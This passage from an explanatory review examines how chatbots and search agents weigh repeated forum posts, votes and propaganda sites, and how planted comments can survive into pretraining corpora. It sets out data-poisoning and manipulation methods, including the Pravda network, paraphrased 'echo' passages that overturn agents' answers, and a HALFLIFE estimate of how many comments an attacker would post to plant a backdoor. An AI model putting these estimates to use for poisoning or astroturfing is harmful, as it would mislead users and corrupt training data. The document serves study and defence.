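Some of those citations may have contributed little to the answers. Mochizuki and colleagues compared sentences in the answers with sentences in the cited pages, and low-barrier pages tended to match less closely than official party, academic or government pages.

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026) repeated their exercise with answers from May 2026. GPT-5 took at most 0.1% of its citations from low-barrier sites in either country, while Gemini took 12.9% for American parties and 17.2% for Japanese ones. These figures are lower than the earlier ones, but they don't establish a trend because the questions and the version of Gemini had changed.

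The second study helps explain where the differences arise. Mochizuki and colleagues compared the citations with ordinary search results and found that when few official party pages came up, Gemini and Claude tended to cite few of them. This suggests that much of the selection happens at the search stage, which fits the Cornell finding that exposure limits how often an attack succeeds. The comparison used the search engine Brave, however, because the companies don't disclose which engines their products use. Telling the models about a user's politics made almost no difference to the kinds of site they cited.

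Citation shares can also change within days. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*, Reddit's share in ChatGPT fell by about 86% in August 2026, while its share fell by only 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in Google's conversational AI Mode. Promptwatch, which tracked the citations, thought the way ChatGPT selects sources had probably changed, but it couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

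Nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause of Reddit's fall. On 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's background searches confined to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, but Search Engine Journal noted that the timing doesn't fully match. Willison (2026) looked for a new instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden text that sets out how it should behave, but couldn't confirm one that discouraged using Reddit. During a similar scare in October 2025, Promptwatch data showing a steep drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit contributed to a sharp fall in Reddit's share price.

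Because an answer can cite several sources, Reddit's 3.83% share of citations before the drop could have put it in a much larger share of answers. If every answer listed ten sources, a site with that share could appear in as many as 38% of answers. A change in source selection mainly affects the exposure rate, the first factor in the Cornell formula. It needn't change what a model does with a planted comment it receives.

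### Data voids and the Pravda network

The Cornell experiment found the highest exposure on subjects that people discuss a lot on forums. Data voids give manipulators a different opportunity, because a search may return only one page. The main evidence on how chatbots handle data voids comes from a dispute over Russian propaganda. This evidence concerns websites more than forum posts, but it involves products that the public uses.

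The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that mostly translate and republish other sources' material. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez argued that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". The audit tested 15 false claims with three styles of prompt ("innocent", "leading" and "malign"), which produced 450 answers (infoDOCKET, 2025). Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

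Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which questions led to Pravda citations. Three questions covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited the network. Five covered details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to them cited it. The other 14 citations came from 160 answers to five of NewsGuard's questions. The researchers argue that if the network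 had influenced the chatbots broadly, they should also have cited its sites when answering the questions about well-known claims, and that they instead cited those sites when there was little else to find.

They also objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, and that it had counted some answers that identified a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. Their own study is limited too, because it tested only 13 questions and asked each chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no", which may encourage a clear denial. Neither team sampled the questions people really ask, so neither 33% nor 5% is an estimate of how often an ordinary user would see Russian propaganda.

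The data-void explanation fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Those errors could have come from other pages, from training or from guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues think guesswork is unlikely because different chatbots made the same errors, but they didn't test the alternatives.

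Both explanations can be true. A network that publishes millions of articles will end up with the only page on many obscure subjects, even without trying to. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, since it translates material without regard to what the Western media have covered. Others have described more deliberate use of data voids. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, says its earlier work showed that hostile actors can influence chatbots by choosing topics with few authoritative sources. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets that all repeat the same specific terms, until AI systems summarise the copies.

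Blocking a network's websites doesn't necessarily keep its claims out of a chatbot's answers. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts making the same claims on VK, a Russian social media platform.

### Audits in 2026

NewsGuard has continued to find that chatbots often repeat false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate had doubled in the year to August 2025. Over that year, AI companies had given their chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline a question. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28% in January 2026. In July, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that chatbots repeated pro-China claims 33% of the time in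 Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attributed the gap to the different sources available in each language.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), from the American broadcaster NPR, compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. In mid-July, they put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

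The remaining quarter is close to NewsGuard's other results, but it includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. NPR counted an answer as muddled if, for example, it opened by accepting a false claim and added a caution several paragraphs later. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Some of the gap between their 5% and NewsGuard's figures may therefore come from different scoring, as well as from different questions, chatbots and dates.

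NPR also checked what a person would have found without a chatbot. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the false claim uncritically. The chatbots left the claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did so more often, although Google's debunked most of the claims and Microsoft Bing's did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the responses counted as failures had given useful context.

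Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. These conditions usually occur together, so it is hard to tell from such audits whether a model is responding to how many pages repeat a claim or to how few contradict it.

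## Whether models treat repetition and votes as evidence

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of hearing no contradiction, because researchers decide what the model reads. Researchers can also compare how much agreement changes a model's answer with how much it should.

### What five agreeing posts are worth

Suppose a buyer thinks a dehumidifier is as likely to be quiet as noisy, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that an owner is twice as likely to post "it's quiet" if the machine really is quiet. One such post doubles the odds, to 2 to 1. If five owners post without influencing one another, each post doubles the odds again:

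1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The odds are now 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If one owner wrote all five posts from five accounts, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, or about 67%, because the last four posts add no new evidence. If the manufacturer wrote them, the odds should stay at 1 to 1, because it would post the same praise for a noisy machine.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the posts are independent, meaning that for a machine of a given loudness, one owner's post doesn't make another's more likely. Many honest posts are only partly independent. Two owners who read the same review before buying may share its mistakes, so the second post adds some evidence, but less than a doubling.

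*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the content of reports can be right both when the reports are copies and when they are independent. In the dehumidifier example, two identical posts justify a probability of 67% if one owner wrote both and 80% if two owners each wrote one. A model given only the text of the posts must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least six percentage points in one of them.

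### Repeated tables and counted witnesses

A fair test therefore has to tell the model where each claim comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this with 13 openly available models, the largest with 72 billion weights. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things, so that a model's training could not favour either side. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

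The researchers first recorded the probability that the model gave each answer when the tables had no sources. They then labelled the tables with invented sources and measured the change:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Here A is the answer in the first source's table. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs the alternative. Its preference for the agency on that pair is 10 percentage points. Because many models favour a table for its position, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

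All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, government agencies ranked highest, newspapers came second, and individual people and social media users ranked lowest. Eleven of the models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The invented social media users had names in the style Reddit suggests to new members, so a Reddit comment labelled as such would probably rank low too.

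Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side an advantage in numbers. One table from a government agency stood against a social media claim, which they presented in three different ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tables from two accounts | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table naming both accounts | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
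| Two tables from the same account | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

The shift is the percentage-point change in source preference compared with one table on each side. A model that counted each account as a witness would shift about as much for one table naming two accounts as for two separate tables, and it wouldn't shift when one account repeated itself.

The models' answers depended more on the number of copies than on the number of accounts. A second table from the same account moved the answers by 30.0 points, and attributing it to a different account added only about four more. With a second table from either account, all 13 models favoured the social media claim. When a single table named both accounts, they still favoured the government's version.

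Part of this pattern is defensible. A second name in a table's heading is a small cue, and when two accounts publish identical tables, it looks more like copying than independent confirmation, so a careful reader might not give them full weight either. But that doesn't explain why one account should become more convincing by repeating itself.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. These instructions weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training removed most of the effect in one small model.

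The test was artificial in ways that could have affected the results. The models had to choose without first reasoning step by step. The two versions were equally plausible, which is rarely true of competing claims on the web. In a repeat of the ranking test that added a "Can't be answered" option, most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the conflict. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

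### Copies, rewording and newer models

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models treat reprints of one news story as separate confirmations. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed reports of them to invented news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted with reports:

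| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted far more false claims when three outlets carried the same text, and a note that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 responded to repetition only when the copies came from different outlets, but in Schuster and colleagues' experiment it favoured a table repeated by a single account. In that experiment the model chose between two conflicting tables, whereas here it judged one claim, so a model's response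 to repetition evidently depends on how the question is put.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, came closest to discounting copies. Its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and with the note it accepted none of the claims. If it had counted the three reprints as one report, it would have accepted about 64%, its rate for a single report with no note. It also rejected true claims that carried the note, and Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. When they allowed "Unsure" as an answer, it chose that for every claim with the note, which is a more reasonable response to one unverified story.

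Organised posters rarely paste the same comment twenty times, so the results for varied wording are more relevant to forums. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim that three outlets reported in different words. This is hard to call a mistake, since three honest reports would look no different. When a note, which a forum thread would not include, described the reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to 36%, while phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted nearly all the claims.

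Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, ran with the smallest reasoning allowance it permits. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models on problems with exact answers. In each problem, two sources made three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt explained how strongly the errors in reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors were uncorrelated, and as one if their errors were perfectly correlated. At two levels in between, they should count as 1.70 and 1.27 reports.

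At those middle levels, the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both run at low reasoning effort, implied almost exactly the correct weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run without reasoning, gave the three agreeing reports too much weight, at about 2.6 and 2.2. It counted them as almost three even when they were effectively copies and should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna, also run without reasoning, gave them too little weight, counting them as less than one report at both middle levels. The models differed in size as well as in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning helped.

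The best models of 2026 can therefore discount shared sources correctly when the prompt describes the sharing in numbers. In a real thread, they would have to infer the sharing from the text, for example that three commenters work for the same agency, and Shao and colleagues didn't test that.

Repetition can also affect a model that isn't weighing evidence. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) looked for this effect in models playing a social media user. They showed the model five successive feeds containing the same post, then had it rate the post's statement and three new ones for truth on a scale from 1 to 7.

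Repetition raised the rating by about one point for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, but by only about a tenth of a point for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5-nano showed no significant change. Repetition raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of importance even more, so the model may have responded to familiarity in general. All four models are small, and their ratings varied as much with the surrounding posts as with the statement itself.

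### Repeated pages crowd out other sources

In those experiments, the researchers gave the model all the evidence. A search agent has to find it first, and Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, found that repetition did most of its damage at that stage. They gave agents 1,114 questions that require linking several facts and let them search 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they left in place a passage known to state the answer and added up to eight "echoes", paraphrased passages that asserted the same wrong answer without support.

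In the main group of four agents, one echo overturned 29–48% of initially correct answers, and eight echoes overturned 58–66%. The larger version of Qwen2.5 was no more resistant than the smaller one. Eight echoes overturned 61% of initially correct answers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 63% in the 32-billion-parameter version.

Echoes of the correct answer worked just as well. Eight of them raised the agents' accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. Search-R1, an agent trained to search by rewarding it for correct answers, normally made about 2.5 searches per question. With eight echoes in the collection, whether true or false, it made about 1.9, because it tended to stop once a passage stated an answer.

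Yang and colleagues then checked whether the agents had found the passage with the correct answer. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had previously got right, it found that passage 53% of the time with one echo and 20% of the time with eight. When it had the passage, it switched to the wrong answer in 39% of cases with one echo and 31% with eight, so extra echoes didn't make switching more likely. Without the passage, it switched in 52% of cases with one echo and 70% with eight.

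This comparison isn't fully controlled, because the questions on which the agent found the passage despite eight echoes may have been easier. Still, it suggests that repeated pages can keep the agent from seeing a contradiction by taking the places in the search results that a better source would have filled.

The effect may be smaller in commercial products. These agents received three passages per search and could search at most four times, so eight echoes could make up two-thirds of what they read. An agent that reads dozens of pages is more likely to find a dissenting one.

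### What Reddit Answers selects from a thread

Votes partly determine the ranking that decides which comments in a forum thread a model reads. To examine this, Goyal and colleagues' audit of Reddit Answers collected the full threads behind the tool's 30,000 answers, a total of 14.68 million comments. They compared the comments that the tool quoted or listed as sources with others in the same thread, which controls for differences between threads, such as subject and popularity.

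A comment's score had the strongest association with selection. When comments were ranked by score within each thread, a rise of one standard deviation in rank was associated with 2.88 times the odds of selection. For a comment with a 5% chance of selection, that would mean a chance of about 13%. The median selected comment ranked at the 91st percentile of its thread, compared with the 45th for comments that weren't selected.

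The odds of selection were also 1.97 times as high for comments that replied directly to the original post as for replies to other comments. Selected comments typically arrived 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. An author's accumulated reputation on Reddit had no clear association with selection beyond the visibility of the comment itself.

The style of a comment made a smaller difference. Goyal and colleagues measured formality and what they call experiential voice, which combines first-person wording, the past tense, and words for feeling and perception. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 1.49 times the odds for formality and 0.79 times the odds for experiential voice. Voters also favored formal comments and disfavored experiential ones, which explains part of these associations. After controlling for score, position and timing, the odds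 ratios were 1.21 for formality and 0.86 for experiential voice.

Based on these figures, an advert written as impersonal advice would have an advantage over an owner's story about her machine. Moderators might also notice the advert sooner, since some already look for comments that sound too much like a product listing.

These are all associations, because Goyal and colleagues couldn't change a comment's score and see how the tool responded. They also don't know whether the tool uses scores directly. A comment may get votes and be selected by the tool because it answers the question well. Their checks suggest that this doesn't explain the main findings on visibility, formality and experiential voice, but they can't rule it out.

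### From several voices to one apparent consensus

Selection removes some of a thread's disagreements before the tool writes anything, and the writing can remove more. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected, and comments Reddit marked as controversial were also less likely to appear.

The rewriting then hides how many people made each remaining claim. First-person singular pronouns such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the selected comments but 0.06% of the words in the answers. Suppose one commenter writes that her dehumidifier kept her awake, and nine others separately say that theirs was silent in a bedroom. If the answer is "quiet, although some models can be noisy at night", readers can't tell that nine people reported the first claim and only one reported the second. Goyal and colleagues call this loss "evidentiary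 flattening".

Reddit Answers quotes some comments and links to them, so a determined reader can recover the count, though many readers probably won't try. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI summaries of social media discussions changed people's impression of what the majority thought.

Other tools also rewrite in this way. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered 1,000 of the same questions with web search, and their answers contained 92% and 72% fewer first-person singular pronouns, respectively, than the Reddit comments. Some of that difference reflects what they read, however, because they mostly used other sources.

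The threads that Reddit Answers retrieved largely determined its answer. For questions from larger communities, it produced nearly identical text about 90% of the time when it retrieved the same threads twice. When it retrieved different threads, it produced nearly identical text in one of 8,657 comparisons.

### How early votes grow

A high score is weaker evidence than it would be if people voted independently, because they can see how others have voted. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a social news site a single extra vote, up or down. An added upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. Since the researchers assigned the votes at random, the quality of the comments can't explain the difference. An added downvote had no lasting effect, because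 other users tended to correct it.

Experiments on Reddit gave more mixed results. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger reported in 2017 that a random early upvote raised the final scores of posts by about 11% on average but did not raise those of comments. Early downvotes lowered final scores by about 5% for posts and 37% for comments. A few fake votes on Reddit may therefore lower the scores of honest comments more than they raise the score of a planted one.

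Someone who buys votes in bulk can raise a comment's score even if no other users follow. Fifty purchased votes add fifty to the score unless Reddit detects and removes them. If Reddit Answers relies on scores, directly or through the order of comments on the page, those votes could affect what it reads, even though they never appear in its answer.

It is less clear whether models give weight to visible vote counts. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested tended to favour the social media account with more followers and the newspaper with the larger circulation. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) found that models acting as social media users were far more likely to engage with posts that had already attracted engagement. Neither experiment shows that a chatbot would find a comment more credible because it had 400 upvotes, since follower counts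 describe the author rather than the comment, and engaging with a post is different from accepting its claims.

### When forum agreement outweighs other sources

The evidence doesn't support the general claim that models treat forums as authentic consensus. When Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting information from labelled sources, social media ranked near the bottom. Some products also make little use of forums. Goyal and colleagues put their advice questions, all taken from Reddit posts, to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4%) pointed to Reddit, and government and medical sites were much more common.

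The low ranking protects an answer only if a more credible source addresses the same point and the model retrieves it. No government agency publishes a table of the quietest dehumidifiers, for example, so a model asked about them may see four agreeing comments and no source that disagrees. That situation is closer to the experiment by Metales and colleagues than to a conflict between a forum and a registry. In that experiment, replacing the invented outlets with Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News didn't raise acceptance for any of the four models, so a source's reputation may matter mainly when another source contradicts it.

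A claim's content can also make models more likely to accept it. Earlier research cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models favour passages more relevant to the question, and a planted comment can address a buyer's question more directly than an official page. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models are more likely to adopt an error if they already consider it a plausible answer. A false claim that a well-known brand is quiet may therefore need fewer supporting posts than the same claim about a brand the model has never encountered.

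Repetition in a model's training data affects what it treats as plausible. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often various names appeared in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose training corpus is public. When the models judged which of two names was more popular, their answers followed those counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia.

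## How forum text gets into training data, or is filtered out

A model can become familiar with a claim through training only if the claim is in the training corpus, and most forum comments probably aren't. Developers collect far more web text than they use, and a comment can drop out at several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many pages each stage removed in preparing the training data for the Allen Institute for AI's model of the same name.

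### The pipeline, stage by stage

Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The developers began with 104 of its crawls, the last from December 2024, which together held 252.6 billion copies of pages. A forum comment could be in those copies only if the site allowed the crawler to visit and the crawler did so while the comment was on the page.

Next, a program called Resiliparse extracts the main text from each page's code, leaving out menus and other surrounding material. Simple rules then remove pages that look like junk. Length limits removed 40% of Olmo 3's pages, and limits on symbols and internal repetition removed another 35%. A few rules delete single lines, such as those containing "items in cart".

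None of these rules checks who wrote a comment or whether it is true. In tests for *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), decoy pages imitating modern web text passed the filters of FineWeb, a large open corpus, 96.7% of the time. Some rules may favour adverts. The filter for the older C4 corpus, for example, drops lines that don't end in punctuation, which would remove a hurried comment and keep a polished one.

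A language filter then keeps pages that are probably in English. By this point, about 15% of Olmo 3's pages were left.

Deduplication removed three-quarters of those. Many were exact copies, often because the crawler had visited a page more than once. Where pages were nearly identical, the developers kept the most recent version. A version of an old thread with a new comment should therefore replace earlier ones, until a moderator deletes the comment and a later crawl captures the page without it.

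Another step looks for passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 85 English words, that recur in otherwise different pages. A 40-word advert pasted under a thousand unrelated articles would usually be too short for this step to catch. The earlier steps wouldn't treat the pages as copies, because the articles differ.

Finally, a small classifier gave each of the remaining 9.7 billion pages a quality score. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% in each, and repeated the best pages, including any comments on them, up to seven times in the training data.

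Most of these filters keep or drop whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends heavily on the page it appears on.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

Early research on poisoning web-scale training data looked at sources that an attacker could identify in advance. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two attacks. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later users download. Others include periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so an attacker can edit an article just before a snapshot is taken. The snapshot will preserve the edit even if editors soon reverse it. The researchers also proposed low-overhead defences.

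Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could succeed without knowing which pages a developer would use, by posting comments across the web. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training corpus:

Pr[included] = Pr[page takes comments] × Pr[comment survives extraction] × Pr[page passes filters]

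Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier ones.

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software. In saved copies of the pages that had comments, they replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extractor Resiliparse and Olmo 3's filters. They posted nothing on real sites, but confirmed on their own test sites that an anonymous comment shows up in the extracted text.

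The last column of this table applies their results to a million crawled pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, so the inclusion probability is

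0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Deduplication made no difference in this test, but the test used a single crawl, which contains fewer repeat copies than the 104 crawls used for Olmo 3.

Graf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents can give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most would fail at once because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments.

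The wording of the planted comments seems to have mattered little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. One page that passed carried a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page scored about 300 times the minimum quality score for its topic.

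### How far the estimate holds

Some pages that display comments don't accept new ones from strangers. Graf and colleagues broke down 372,883 pages with comments by type of comment software and found that only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the inclusion probability to about 0.03% and raise the number of attempts needed to get 250 documents included to about 820,000.

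That adjustment is rough. An attacker could register accounts and so post on more pages, but some open forms have spam filters or moderators that don't show up in a saved copy of the page. The breakdown must also have come from a different sample, because it contains about twice as many pages with comments as the main sample has pages in total.

Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used for Olmo 3. But the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left after filtering and deduplication, while the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages.

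Comments would look more important in a fairer comparison, among only the pages that pass the filters. If someone posted on every page with comments, about 0.28% of crawled pages would carry the planted text and pass the rule-based and language filters. Only about 15% of all crawled pages pass those filters, so the planted text would be on nearly 2% of the pages left, assuming deduplication affected all pages equally. That figure indicates how much of the corpus is open to comments, and a real campaign could reach only a tiny part of it.

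The estimate is also a poor guide to forums. WordPress, which many blogs and small websites use, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, while the forum programs phpBB and vBulletin together appeared on less than 1%. The estimate mostly excludes large forums that block crawlers.

Other developers' filters could produce a different figure. According to *FLUX* (2026), pipelines built on Common Crawl vary in their details but share much the same core design, which gives some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that used different filters for different subjects, with no quality classifier for mathematics. It started with 245 billion pages, some from private suppliers. The leading commercial developers may use yet another approach.

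### Rewriting and advertisements

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. The 0.13% figure doesn't account for this stage, so Graf and colleagues tested it separately on pages that had passed every filter. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked whether the planted material remained.

Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived rewriting in 65.3% of the pages. Text that depended on exact wording or strange characters mostly disappeared. Planted strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, and the trigger phrase for another attack survived in 6.7%. Rewriting may therefore stop many backdoors while leaving most ordinary praise intact. If a developer rewrote every page, the inclusion probability for such praise would fall only to about 0.09%.

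Rewriting can also make a comment harder to recognise. The claim and its question-and-answer format both survived in only 34.3% of pages. Nearly half of the pages that kept the claim lost the format, which would leave a later filter with less evidence that the claim had come from a member of the public.

Newer cleaning tools could have a similar effect. *UltraX* (2026) instructs a model to delete the headings of comment sections and to keep text when in doubt. Comments left without their heading may look like part of the article. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a stricter system that deletes about a quarter of pages and rewrites 30%. It gives pure promotion the lowest score for educational value, but a page that mixes promotion with some real information scores higher.

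Ordinary online advertisements got into crawled text much less often than comments did. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when someone opens the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler couldn't read, and the little text the researchers could extract did not come from advertisers. Buying adverts through ad networks is therefore unlikely to get a company's message into a corpus, but disguising the message as a comment might.

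### Votes and forum style as signals of quality

Developers have also used forum votes to decide which other web pages to keep. To train GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, a public successor to that dataset, used the same threshold and contains about 17 million documents. The votes applied to the Reddit post, so a page could qualify because people liked the headline.

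A score threshold of 3 is easy to reach with a few friends or purchased votes. It is also imprecise because Reddit slightly alters the scores it shows to confuse spam bots, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020).

Votes play a less direct part in DCLM, an open corpus and research project. *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains that the developers took their quality classifier's examples of good text from synthetic exchanges with an AI assistant and from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. They paired each ELI5 question with its highest-scoring answer, which had to have a score of at least 5.

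The classifier gives higher scores to web pages whose wording resembles its examples, without using votes on the pages themselves. The preferences of ELI5 voters therefore affect which pages from the whole web enter the corpus. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the terms that raise a page's score most, including "Question:", "Answer:", "ELI5" and "Edit:", which Reddit users often write when they add to a post.

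Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how such filters change the mix of text. They started with a corpus that had already gone through rule-based filters and deduplication, and compared DCLM's classifier with that of FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb selected for educational value:

| Type of page | Before quality filter | After DCLM | After FineWeb-Edu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
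| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

DCLM's filter thus mostly removes the kind of page a dehumidifier maker would publish about its product, but favours the kind of forum thread that might praise the machine. FineWeb-Edu's filter reduces both kinds. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu also predict Reddit text less well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 29.9, compared with 23.8 for models trained on ordinary FineWeb.

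Recent open projects still use forum text as an example of high-quality writing. Olmo 3 trained its quality classifier on ELI5 and three collections of chatbot conversations. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also tested ELI5. Olmo 3's ELI5 examples came from a collection published in 2019, so votes bought on the forum today could not change them. A comment writer can still imitate the style, but one short comment will have little effect on the classifier's score for a long page.

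Purchased votes could matter more when developers use scores to choose which replies a model learns from. *TuringAdvice* (2020) describes a training set of 616,000 Reddit comments offering advice. Each had a score of at least 10 and at least a tenth of the score of the best advice in its thread. When developers use scores to label which of two replies people prefer, a few dozen fake votes could change which reply the training data presents as better.

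### Reddit as a separate source

Some corpora have taken Reddit comments directly instead of from a web crawl. The Allen Institute's first open corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024), included 377 million Reddit documents containing 89 billion tokens, about 3% of the total. Comments needed at least three upvotes and 500 characters to be included. The length rule would have excluded most of the short planted comments in the experiments described so far, though a seller could easily write a longer one.

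*Dolma* reports that the developers also tested keeping conversations together, but got better results when they treated each post or comment as a separate document. Separating them removes the context that might expose an advert. If someone replies "this account only ever praises one brand", the reply may appear in a different part of training from the comment it refers to, or not at all.

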